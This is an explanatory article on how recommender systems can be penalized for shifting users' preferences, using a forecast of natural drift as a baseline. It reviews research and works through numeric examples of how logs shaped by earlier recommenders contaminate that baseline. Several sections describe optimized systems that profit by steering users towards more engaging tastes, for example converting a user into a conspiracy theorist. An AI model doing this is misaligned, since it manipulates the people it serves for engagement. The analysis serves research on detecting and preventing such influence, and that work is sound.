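# Natural-drift baselines learned from users already shaped by recommender systems

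## How a penalty on preference change uses a forecast of natural drift

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection to show a particular person. Streaming services, online shops, social networks and news aggregators all use them, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lists unwanted changes in users' preferences among the drawbacks of relying on them so heavily. The system shows the user a slate, the set of items displayed at one time, and records what the user chooses from it. The recommender policy is the rule that determines the next slate from the user's history of slates and choices.

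Platforms mostly judge a policy by engagement, such as clicks, saves and minutes watched, and for years they usually targeted the next click or so. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from these short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention, meaning whether the user comes back. Return visits are sparse and hard to trace to a particular recommendation, so the team, at Pinterest, trains its ranking models on earlier behaviour that predicts return, such as saving an image or following a long trail of related ones. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

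### Why long-run engagement can reward changing the user

Engagement over a year depends on what the system shows and on what the user has come to like by then, which is partly a result of what the system has shown. Some preferences also produce more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. More content may exist for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a lukewarm taste for many. If a designer optimizes a policy for total engagement over a long horizon, typically by reinforcement learning (trial and error on cumulative reward), the policy can score well by moving users towards the tastes that produce more engagement, even if nobody intends it.

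*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. If a system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

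Shortening the horizon helps only partly, because clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, beyond the period a short-horizon system optimizes for. A system can also return to optimizing over a long horizon in a less obvious way, if it greedily ranks items by a predicted long-term metric and its operators keep retraining the predictor on data the ranking produced. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop amounts to the improvement step of reinforcement learning, though they add that real pipelines are messier than their sketch. These arguments concern incentives. According to the 2022 paper, nobody had measured how much harmful influence real platforms have on preferences.

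### Why designers do not penalize every change

People's preferences change even without a recommender system's influence, so a penalty on every preference change would also penalize natural drift. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of evidence that people's wants change with age, circumstances, hunger or fatigue, and even through the act of choosing. They regard preference change as natural but worry about large or rapid shifts that a system drives.

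A penalty on all change would also reward the system for keeping people's preferences as they are, which is usually called lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences and fix them as the standard. The best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to draw him back if he loses interest. Periodically recording his preferences again may not solve this, since while he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more of the same.

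Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, think it is close to hopeless for designers to instead specify which preferences are good and reward the system for producing them. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action, and users' preferences are their main example. For example, there may be no defensible ranking of political outlooks, and a company might do wrong by building one into its software.

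The penalty applies only to the difference between how a user's preferences change and a forecast of how they would have changed without the recommender's influence. This forecast is called the natural-drift baseline. The penalty is meant to catch the induced shift, which is the part of the actual change that the recommender policy causes.

### The penalty, term by term

In the 2022 paper Carroll and colleagues write a user's preferences at time step $t$ as a vector $u_t$, which is just a list of numbers, and describe every item by a list $x$ of the same length. One can picture the entries as features of the content, such as its topic or tone. The engagement a user gets from the chosen item $x_t$ is the product of the two lists:

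$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$$

This means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The total is large when the item has much of what the user likes.

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a recommender policy. So $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user prefers at step $t$ after living with policy $\pi$, and $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks from the slate that $\pi$ has assembled. The designers then name a "safe" trajectory, $u_{0:T}^{\text{safe}}$: a course of preferences, from step 0 to step $T$, that they are willing to trust. The distance between the two courses is

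$$D(u_{0:T}^{\pi}, u_{0:T}^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Both terms score the same items, the ones the user actually picks under $\pi$. The first term uses the preferences the user has now, and the second uses the preferences the user would have had on the safe course. $D$ is the first score minus the second, averaged over chance (the $\mathbb{E}$) and summed over the time steps. If someone has come to love a kind of video that would otherwise have bored them, the first score is high, the second is low, and $D$ is large.

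$D$ is only loosely a distance. A shift in preferences adds nothing to $D$, however large it is, if it leaves the value of the chosen items unchanged, and $D$ is negative if the user would have liked those items better on the safe course. $D$ increases when preferences change in a way that makes the policy's own offerings look good, which is the kind of change one would suspect a policy of producing. The paper allows that other measures could be used instead.

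The paper proposes two safe trajectories. The first holds the user's initial preferences $u_0$ constant, which the paper calls very crude because of the lock-in problem described above. The second is "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes a user would undergo with direct access to all content, the capacity to take it all in, and full control over how their preferences develop. No such users exist, so there is no data on them.

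As a substitute, the paper uses a random recommender, $\pi^{\text{rnd}}$, which fills its slates at random so that they mirror the overall mix of content. The natural course of a user's preferences, written $u_t^{\pi_{\text{rnd}}}$, is then the course they would take if the user saw only such slates. This kind of natural-drift baseline is a random-slate baseline. It is appealing because a random policy doesn't steer users and, unlike a curated slate, can't give them a skewed idea of what content exists. The paper treats it as an approximation to having no recommender.

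Three totals are enough to write down the full objective. Each takes the items the user picks under $\pi$, scores them, and adds up the average scores over all time steps. $G_{\text{now}}$ scores them by the user's current preferences, so it is plain long-run engagement. $G_{\text{init}}$ scores them by the initial preferences $u_0$, and $G_{\text{rnd}}$ by the preferences the user would have had under random slates. The distance $D$ from either safe course is then just a difference between two totals, and the objective rewards engagement and subtracts both distances:

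$$G_{\text{now}} - \nu_1 \left(G_{\text{now}} - G_{\text{init}}\right) - \nu_2 \left(G_{\text{now}} - G_{\text{rnd}}\right)$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much a departure from each safe course costs. With both at zero, this is ordinary long-run engagement.

The expression has a simpler form. Each distance contains $G_{\text{now}}$ again, so one can collect the copies and divide by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$, which changes nothing about which policy is best so long as the two weights sum to less than one. The result is

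$$G_{\text{now}} + \nu_1' \, G_{\text{init}} + \nu_2' \, G_{\text{rnd}}$$

where each new weight is the old one divided by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$. Carroll and colleagues give all three scores equal weight in training, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. They think of the sum as a hedge between several imperfect ideas of what is good for the user, and they accept that it will sometimes penalize a harmless policy, because no list of safe courses is complete.

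This second form shows that the baseline acts as a scoring rule inside the objective. The forecast specifies the tastes the user would have after natural drift, and the objective rewards the system for serving those tastes, whatever they are. An error in the forecast therefore changes which items the system is rewarded for recommending.

### Other definitions of natural change

Farquhar and colleagues start from a different aim. They want a system with no incentive to move the user's preferences, which is weaker than a system that leaves them alone, since side effects can remain. Their method is to reward an action only for the effects that do not run through the delicate part of the world. To compute that, one replaces the real future preferences with values from a "natural distribution", meaning the preferences that would have followed some default action, and works out the reward as if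 those were the user's preferences. The paper offers three ways to estimate the distribution:

| Approach | Where the substituted preferences come from | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation of how preferences would evolve under a hypothetical, trustworthy policy | The designers can simulate the whole system well enough |
| State baseline | A rule for how preferences evolve from their previous state, with no policy specified | The designers know how preferences tend to evolve naturally |
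| Fixed state | A recorded state, such as the initial preferences, held constant | The designers can record that state and expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two heuristics for when it is unavailable. The random-slate baseline is a policy baseline with the random recommender as the trustworthy policy, and holding $u_0$ constant is a fixed state. The substituted preferences must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, so the forecast must describe a course of events other than the one the system brings about. If the preferences are drawn from a forecast under the system's own policy, the calculation becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and the incentive to change the user returns.

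The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the most general definition. It speaks of a person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. It also assumes an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is then the probability distribution

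$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}), \qquad \xi^{\theta} = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$$

Here $\xi^{\theta}$ is a sequence of cognitive states over $H$ steps, and the bar means "given that". Under this definition, a policy influences a person if it produces a distribution over such sequences that differs from the baseline. The baseline is a distribution because people change partly by chance, so two users who start out alike may change in different ways even with no system involved.

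One can build an objective on this definition by scoring each action with the evaluations the person would have held under inaction, weighted by how probable each is. The 2024 paper classes both earlier proposals as objectives of this kind. The last term of the simplified objective above does the same thing, with random slates in place of inaction. The definition does not specify what inaction would be for a news feed, which has to show something, and the paper concedes that the notion is hard to ground in practice.

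The idea is still in use. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint, whereas the other proposals use a penalty or a substituted score. At each step they measure the gap between a user's expected preferences under the candidate policy and under a reference policy $\pi_0$. They cap the gap at each step and its total over time. They leave the choice of $\pi_0$ open. It might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in the case of educational software.

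### The unobserved quantity in every version

All these definitions require information about a user that no one has recorded. If a woman has used an engagement-optimized feed for three years, the platform has her slates and choices from that time, but no record of her over the same period with random slates or with no feed. Carroll and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that true counterfactuals never appear in their data, so they have to estimate them.

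The logs record what a user saw and what she picked, but not her preferences, so inferring her preferences $u_t$ requires assuming a model of how people choose, given what they like. Using such a model, Carroll and colleagues train a preference-dynamics model, which predicts how preferences will change given what the user sees. They then run it forward under random slates to obtain the natural course of her preferences.

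Using a fixed state as the baseline still amounts to a forecast that nothing would have changed. It also requires knowing that state, and if the platform did not measure a user's preferences when she joined, someone must infer them from what she did afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues say that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects their method uses without further assumptions, of a kind one can safely make only in a simulation. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume for their analysis that the rules of preference change are known, but note that in practice one would have to learn them.

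Natural-drift baselines are usually learned from the platform's own logs. The users in those logs were already choosing from slates picked by an earlier recommender policy.

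## How earlier recommender influence enters the baseline

That earlier policy can distort a natural-drift baseline in three ways. The forecast may start from preferences the policy has already changed (a contaminated start). The preference-dynamics model may have learned a rule for how preferences change that includes the policy's influence (contaminated dynamics). Or the policy may have altered the user's surroundings, such as the accounts she follows and the content people produce, which may continue to influence her after the policy is gone (a contaminated environment). All three can occur at once, but they distort the forecast by different amounts, as a small example shows.

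### A taste for sensational news

Let $u$ be a user's taste for sensational news, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the sensational share of her slate. At each step her taste changes as follows:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.1\,(0.3 - u_t) + 0.2\,(s - u_t)$$

The middle term is natural drift, which closes a tenth of the gap between her current taste and 0.3, where it would settle without a recommender. The last term is the recommender's pull, which closes a fifth of the gap between her taste and the slate. With no recommender, the last term is absent. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for real readers.

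Suppose an old system has been running for years with $s = 0.9$. Her taste stops changing where the two pulls cancel out, at $u = 0.7$. An engineer now fits a preference-dynamics model to the logs of users like her, and leaves out the slate. (To keep things simple, suppose the logs reveal $u$ itself.) Because $s$ was always 0.9, the true rule reduces to

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.3\,(0.7 - u_t)$$

and this is the rule the engineer recovers. It predicts every user in the logs perfectly. It also puts the natural resting point at 0.7.

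Next, the platform tests a new system that keeps the user's taste at 0.7, for instance by continuing to show the same slates. The penalty here is the size of the gap, ten steps ahead, between her taste under the new system and the baseline's forecast. This is simpler than the distance $D$ that Carroll and colleagues use.

| Baseline | Starting taste | Resting point | Forecast at step 10 | Penalty for keeping her at 0.7 |
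|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated dynamics, today's start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Clean dynamics, today's start | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Clean dynamics, clean start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With natural drift alone, her taste would be 0.44 after ten steps. Each step leaves nine tenths of the gap to 0.3, which gives $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9^{10}$. The old system moved her taste by 0.40 in total. The baseline includes 0.14 of that shift because the forecast starts from today's taste, and the other 0.26 because it uses the contaminated dynamics.

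### Contaminated start

The main method in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues starts its forecast from a user's present preferences. In an appendix, they note that previous policies have already biased the users, whose preferences may now be extreme, so a forward forecast will miss some of the unwanted effects. They therefore treat it as a separate problem to estimate how a user would have developed under another policy from her first day on the platform.

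A contaminated start matters less if people's tastes return to what they were once the influence stops. In the running example they do, so the error shrinks from 0.14 after ten steps to 0.05 after twenty and 0.02 after thirty. A designer who forecasts far enough ahead could almost ignore the error.

Other models of preference change give no such comfort. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also score a user's liking for an item by the product of two lists, here her preferences $p$ and the item's features $q$. Each list is scaled to length one, so the product $p^\top q$ runs from −1 to 1. After she consumes the item, her preferences become

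$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

where $\eta$ sets how impressionable she is, and the result is scaled back to length one. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it, they move away. Repetition is powerful under this rule. With $\eta = 0.2$, a faint liking of 0.1 grows to 0.97 after twenty showings of the same item.

This equation has no term that moves her preferences back when the recommendations stop. A forecast without a recommender therefore stays at her current preferences, so a system that keeps her there incurs no penalty, even if the designers know the dynamics exactly. Deleting the natural-drift term from the running example has the same effect and would change the middle row of the table from 0.26 to 0. Experiments are needed to determine whether real users return to their earlier preferences or stay changed.

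Dean and Morgenstern also point out that a platform learns what someone likes by recommending things to her, and in their model each recommendation changes what she likes. A baseline that begins with a new user's first recorded choices therefore starts slightly after recommendations have begun to change her preferences.

### Contaminated dynamics

The engineer leaves out the slate, but many standard methods go further and assume that preferences do not change at all. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give the example of matrix factorization, which fills in the gaps in a table of users' ratings and assumes that the underlying ratings are fixed. They analyze contextual bandits, algorithms that learn from the response to each recommendation while still trying out alternatives. In their analysis, the algorithm treats a user's tastes as constant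 even though its recommendations change them.

Under certain conditions, a recommender algorithm learns its users' preferences, but only as they are after the algorithm has influenced them. The more it relies on what it has already learned instead of trying other items, the more it can polarize its users. A platform can therefore know accurately what its users like without knowing what they would have liked if the algorithm had not influenced them.

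Carroll and colleagues make the obvious fix and include the slate in their model. It predicts the next choice from past slates and choices, so in principle it can tell the recommender's pull from natural drift. But if every slate in the logs had $s = 0.9$, a forecast for random slates would extrapolate beyond the data. They hope to avoid this problem with real data from many diverse policies.

The experiment tested the method under favourable conditions. The team trained and checked the model on 10,000 simulated ten-step histories, collected under a mixture of policies. For 1,000 simulated users, the model's forecast of drift under random slates was close to the true drift, although it had no training data from that policy. But the forecast began before the users had any history with a recommender. The result therefore supports learning the dynamics from varied logs, but does not show how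 well the method works with uniform logs or with users whom an older system has already influenced.

A baseline with contaminated dynamics fails to penalize a system that keeps people where they are, and it also penalizes one that lets them recover. Suppose a new system's slates always match the user's current taste, so they exert no pull. The user drifts from 0.7 to 0.44 in ten steps, exactly as she would with no recommender. The contaminated forecast is still 0.70, so the system incurs a penalty of 0.26.

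That result depends on counting gaps in both directions. The distance $D$ in the 2022 paper can be negative, so her recovery would not by itself raise the penalty there. The error instead affects the last term of the objective, which scores the chosen items by the forecast tastes. With a forecast of 0.70 instead of 0.44, sensational items score higher than they should, and a system that stops serving them loses that reward.

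Suppose a newcomer's taste is still 0.3 when the platform starts giving her slates with $s = 0.9$, and in ten steps it rises to 0.69. The contaminated model, starting from 0.3, forecasts the same rise, so the penalty is zero. With clean dynamics, the penalty would have been 0.39. Her clean starting point does not help, because the learned rule includes the old system's pull in the natural drift it predicts for users on the platform.

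Most corrections for bias in logs address a different fault. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, reports that simulators that model users from historical data often ignore bias in which interactions the data contain. One exception is SOFA, a simulator described in *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022). People are more likely to rate popular items and items they expect to enjoy, so SOFA weights each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of appearing in the data. This corrects for missing ratings, but not for accurate ratings that would have been different without the recommender. With this correction, the engineer in the example would estimate the 0.7 more accurately.

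### Contaminated environment

A forecast can start from the right preferences, apply the right dynamics and still be wrong, because people respond to the content available to them, and recommenders affect what gets made. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, note that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on their customers' behaviour. A recommender that changes what people consume may therefore change the whole collection they can choose from.

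This matters most for a random-slate baseline, since random slates reflect the available content. Suppose 30% of news items were once sensational, but the figure is now 60% because publishers learned what gets read during years of the old system. A random slate then has $s = 0.6$, and users who see only random slates settle at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The ten-step forecast for a user at 0.7 today is 0.51, compared with 0.31 under the old mix of content, so the penalty for keeping her at 0.7 falls from 0.39 to 0.19. A newcomer at 0.3 is forecast to rise to 0.49, so a system can push her that far without penalty.

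Earlier recommendations can also distort a baseline measured with no recommender. If she still follows the accounts the old system suggested, her taste will settle above 0.3 when the feed is switched off, and the designers would mistake that level for her natural one.

### Simulations of retraining on recommender-shaped data

The old system in the example was fixed, but real platforms keep retraining their systems on new data that reflect what the previous version recommended. Chaney and colleagues demonstrated early on how this loop affects people's recorded behaviour.

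They simulated communities of 100 users. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item she had not picked before. To choose, she multiplied her own estimate of each item's value by a factor that shrank the further down the recommended list the item appeared, then took the item with the highest product. Her estimates captured 98% of an item's true value on average. They compared six recommenders. Four ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of social contacts, or by matrix factorization. The other two were a random ordering and an "ideal" system that had access to the true values.

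The team ran two schedules, each with ten random seeds. In the first, users spent 50 steps with new items in random order, the recommender trained once, and users then spent 50 steps with its recommendations. In the second, there were ten initial steps, and the recommender retrained at every one of the remaining 90. (The paper also speaks of 1,000 time intervals, but both schedules add up to 100.)

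To measure how alike users became, the team paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen, and compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations. With a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With constant retraining, it rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and kept growing with the number of cycles without a corresponding gain in value to the users. Users who got less value also tended to have become more like the user they were paired with.

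Users' preferences are fixed in this simulation, so it provides no evidence that recommenders change what people like. But an engineer who inferred preferences from these users' choices without accounting for the order of the list would wrongly conclude that their tastes were converging. A recommender can therefore contaminate the baseline's preference dynamics even if it influences only behaviour.

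In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulate users who have no preferences among the items recommended to them. Each user picks one of 30 recommended items at random and nearly always rates it highly. The team tested eight algorithms and a simple popularity ranking over 50 rounds of retraining, using four datasets of films, music and product reviews. Almost every algorithm reduced the diversity of recommendations across the user base, and the recommended items became popular much faster than they would have under random recommendation. Because the users choose at random, the narrowing must come from the algorithms and the retraining. It is not inevitable, since re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items had an effect that lasted through all 50 rounds, though the effect was sometimes small on sparse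 data.

The findings for individual users have been less stable. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular products. A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the gain in individual variety is an illusion. In the newer simulation, users accept a recommendation with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The team ran 24 monthly rounds of retraining with eight recommenders, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. A comparison of the final month alone often shows more varied consumption at higher adoption rates, but at any given rate, individual variety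 declines from month to month.

Effects on the population differed between the two datasets. Under one algorithm, inequality in how often Amazon customers bought each product rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. Similarity between Amazon customers more than doubled under three of the algorithms, while similarity between Last.fm listeners increased by at most 15%.

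Individual variety also declined at an adoption rate of zero, when users accepted no recommendations, so the recommender can't explain the whole decline. The decline at zero adoption results from how the simulated users choose for themselves. They consider a mix of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own past and 20% unfamiliar ones, and the simulation updates this mix after every round. With no adoption, this produces a kind of natural drift towards habit. At higher adoption rates, though, recommendations have helped determine which items are popular and which are in a user's past. The recommender therefore influences the user's "autonomous" choices even when the user ignores its list, and it would also influence a baseline built from those choices.

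In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the simulated users' preferences change. A language model plays each user, guided by a profile it wrote from a real person's Amazon history. It revises the profile every five cycles to reflect later choices. The team ran 15 cycles of recommending, choosing and retraining, with about 4,900 users of office products and 19,400 users of toys. The range of product categories offered to each user narrowed in nearly every case.

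The average overlap between two users' lists varied with the type of recommender. For office products, it ended at 0.223 for SASRec, a conventional model that scores items one by one, and at 0.064 for OneRec, which generates a code for the next item piece by piece. These figures come from a language model playing shoppers, and real shoppers may behave differently. The simulated users' starting point is also contaminated, because their profiles come from purchases on a site that was already recommending products.

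*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulates an even tighter loop, using recommenders built on language models. By default, the simulation records every recommended item as consumed and adds it to the training data. Popularity bias grew, and exposure increasingly reinforced itself. That setting is close to a worst case because users cannot decline a recommendation, but the framework can also mix in an adjustable share of real interactions.

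### How the baseline moves with each refit

None of these simulations includes a penalty on preference change. When a platform adds one and regularly refits the baseline on recent logs, the baseline used to calculate the penalty shifts along with users' preferences.

In the news-reader example, this time no recommender has yet influenced the readers, and the system starts with a correct baseline of 0.3. If the penalty is strong enough that the system gains by holding users 0.05 above the baseline, but no further, it sets $s$ to 0.375 and users settle at 0.35. At the end of the year, the engineer refits the model on the new logs, again leaving out the slate, and estimates the natural resting point as 0.35. The system can now hold users at 0.40 for the same penalty as before.

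| Round | Baseline | Sensational share $s$ | Where users settle | Penalty | Total shift from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

After eight rounds users are at 0.7, where the old system held them, and the penalty has never exceeded 0.05. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each refit is a sensible update on the latest data and the system always stays close to the current baseline. Keeping older logs in the training data slows this process but does not reverse it. If each refit gives equal weight to the previous baseline and the new logs, the baseline rises by 0.025 per round.

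Eventually the process stops, because slates cannot be more than 100% sensational or because the platform stops changing its policy. The baseline then stops moving, but this does not show that the model has found people's natural preferences. Research on performative prediction studies models that change the population they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) summarizes a main result of the field, which is that repeated retraining can converge to a model that has the lowest error on the population it has itself produced.

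*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the harder case in which the population's response depends on the whole history of models, with music recommendation as an example. There too, a sequence of models can be stable in the sense that no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data the sequence brought about. Retraining then gives no reason to change anything. As long as the slates stay at 0.9, the engineer's model with its resting point of 0.7 is stable in this sense and its predictions are perfect.

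Data from outside the loop can keep the baseline stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related loop in which the system produces the content itself. In each round, a generative model offers several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the developers retrain the model on these picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards the model's average output. If the developers train only on the picks, any item with a large enough head start can take over, until the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it. If they mix in a large enough share of fixed reference data every round, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes that, on platforms where AI agents act on users' behalf, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on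 how much of the data still comes from users' own preferences.

The same remedy works in the running example, up to a point. Suppose each refit gives a weight $a$ to data from people whose taste is still 0.3, and the rest to the latest logs, where users are 0.05 above the current baseline $b$. The next baseline is then $0.3a + (1-a)(b + 0.05)$, which stops moving at

$$b = 0.3 + 0.05\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

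With a weight of one fifth on the outside data, the baseline stops at 0.50, and with one half it stops at 0.35. Outside data limit how far the baseline can move, but the baseline still ends up above 0.3 unless the outside data get all the weight. The 0.3 in the formula stands for the outside group's actual taste, so if the old system held that group at 0.7, refitting keeps the baseline at or above 0.7.

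## Why interaction logs often cannot separate natural from induced change

The engineer in the running example went wrong by leaving out the slate, so the obvious repair is to put it back in. Suppose the engineer records $s$ at every step and fits a model of the correct form:

$$u_{t+1} - u_t = k\,(m - u_t) + r\,(s_t - u_t)$$

Here $m$ is the natural resting point, $k$ is the speed of natural drift and $r$ is the strength of the recommender's pull. The true values are $m = 0.3$, $k = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$. Whether they can be recovered from the logs depends on which slates the old system showed. If several sets of values fit the logs equally well, the logs do not identify the true set, and collecting more logs of the same kind will not help.

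### A slate that never varies

With $s$ always at 0.9, the model's right-hand side becomes $(km + 0.9r) - (k + r)\,u$, which is a straight line in $u$. The logs show what that line is:

$$\text{change} = 0.21 - 0.3\,u$$

A line has only a height and a slope, so the engineer gets two equations, $km + 0.9r = 0.21$ and $k + r = 0.3$, for three unknowns. The engineer can pick a value for $r$ and then solve for $k$ and $m$.

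| Recommender's pull $r$ | Speed of natural drift $k$ | Natural resting point $m$ | Forecast at step 10, starting from 0.7 | Penalty for keeping her at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

All five rows make the same predictions for every user in the logs. The top row is the earlier contaminated model, in which the recommender has no effect, and the row with $r = 0.20$ is the true model. Based on the logs alone, the right penalty for keeping the user at 0.7 could be anything from 0 to 0.35. Fitting software will usually return a single answer anyway, but its starting values or a built-in bias toward small coefficients will determine which one.

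Even the line is available only while users have different tastes. Once everybody has settled at 0.7, the logs contain one point on it.

The engineer can recover the correct baseline by adding logs from similar users whose slates had $s = 0.5$. The line for these users is $0.13 - 0.3u$. At any taste, their change per step is 0.08 lower than for users with the more sensational slate, and the slates differ by 0.4, so $r = 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2$. The two earlier equations then give $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$.

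### A slate that follows the user's taste

Few recommenders show everyone the same thing. Suppose instead that the old system personalized its slates and always aimed a little above the user's current taste, with $s = u + 0.2$. The logs now contain plenty of different slates. A user at 0.1 gets 0.3, and a user at 0.6 gets 0.8. But the gap between slate and taste is always 0.2, so the recommender always adds $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the change is

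$$0.1\,(0.3 - u) + 0.04 = 0.1\,(0.7 - u)$$

This is exactly how tastes would change if the recommender had no effect and tastes drifted naturally towards 0.7 at a speed of 0.1. Any values with $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7 - 2r$ fit equally well. So this time the engineer gets the speed of natural drift right, but still can't tell which value tastes naturally drift towards.

Recording slates therefore helps only if they vary independently of the user's state. Two users with the same taste must sometimes get different slates, for reasons unrelated to where their tastes are heading. If a fault in the system occasionally made slates 0.1 more sensational than the rule prescribes, the affected users' tastes would rise by an extra 0.02 at the next step, which would reveal $r$. But a little variation of this kind gives only a rough estimate of $r$, and because $m = 0.7 - 2r$, the error in $m$ is twice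 as large. An engineer who estimates $r$ as 0.15 will put the natural resting point at 0.4.

One shortcut with this formula is to take $r$ from psychology experiments and estimate the rest from the logs. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) describe two established effects that resemble the two terms of the example. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more the more often we see them, which they model with the same equation as the recommender's pull. The other is hedonic adaptation, in which satisfaction eventually returns to a baseline.

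The size of such effects is less certain than their existence. In an advertising experiment the paper describes, each further exposure to a product's design raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If $r$ ranged similarly, from 0.03 to 0.2, the resting point could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.3. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their models fit data from real recommender systems well.

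### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers met this problem decades ago. They often need to learn how a machine or chemical process responds to its input while a controller is adjusting that input in response to the output, and they may be unable to switch the controller off for safety or production reasons. They call this task closed-loop identification. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) is a standard treatment, and one of its examples has nearly the same algebra as the personalized slate.

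Up to notation, the process has an output $y$ and an input $w$, and the controller sets the input in proportion to the output:

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha\, y_t + \beta\, w_t + \text{noise}, \qquad w_t = g\, y_t$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $y_{t+1} = (\alpha + \beta g)\,y_t + \text{noise}$. The data depend only on $\alpha + \beta g$, so adding any number $\gamma$ to $\beta$ and subtracting $\gamma g$ from $\alpha$ gives an equally good fit. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing $g$ does not help. A platform engineer with the full source code of the old recommender could therefore be no better able to determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ than one without it.

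The engineer also cannot tell from the data whether they were sufficient to identify the process without knowing something about the process or the controller beforehand. Gustavsson and colleagues show that adding any multiple of the controller's rule to the model of the process leaves the observed relation between input and output unchanged. A preference-dynamics model that predicts held-out logs perfectly may therefore still be wrong about natural drift.

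The first of two standard solutions is to switch between controllers. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through the case of two controllers and finds that the solution is unique if and only if their values of $g$ differ. In the running example, suppose that for part of the period the system matched each user's taste exactly, so that $s = u$. The change in that part of the logs is $0.03 - 0.1u$, compared with $0.07 - 0.1u$ in the rest. The difference of 0.04 comes from slates that differ by 0.2, so $r = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2$, as before. The two rules together identify the recommender's pull, even though both personalize every slate and neither includes any randomness.

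For linear systems without outside input, Gustavsson and colleagues find that the number of different controllers, or rules, must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs. A platform that described each slate with 40 numbers and each user's taste with 10 would need at least five rules.

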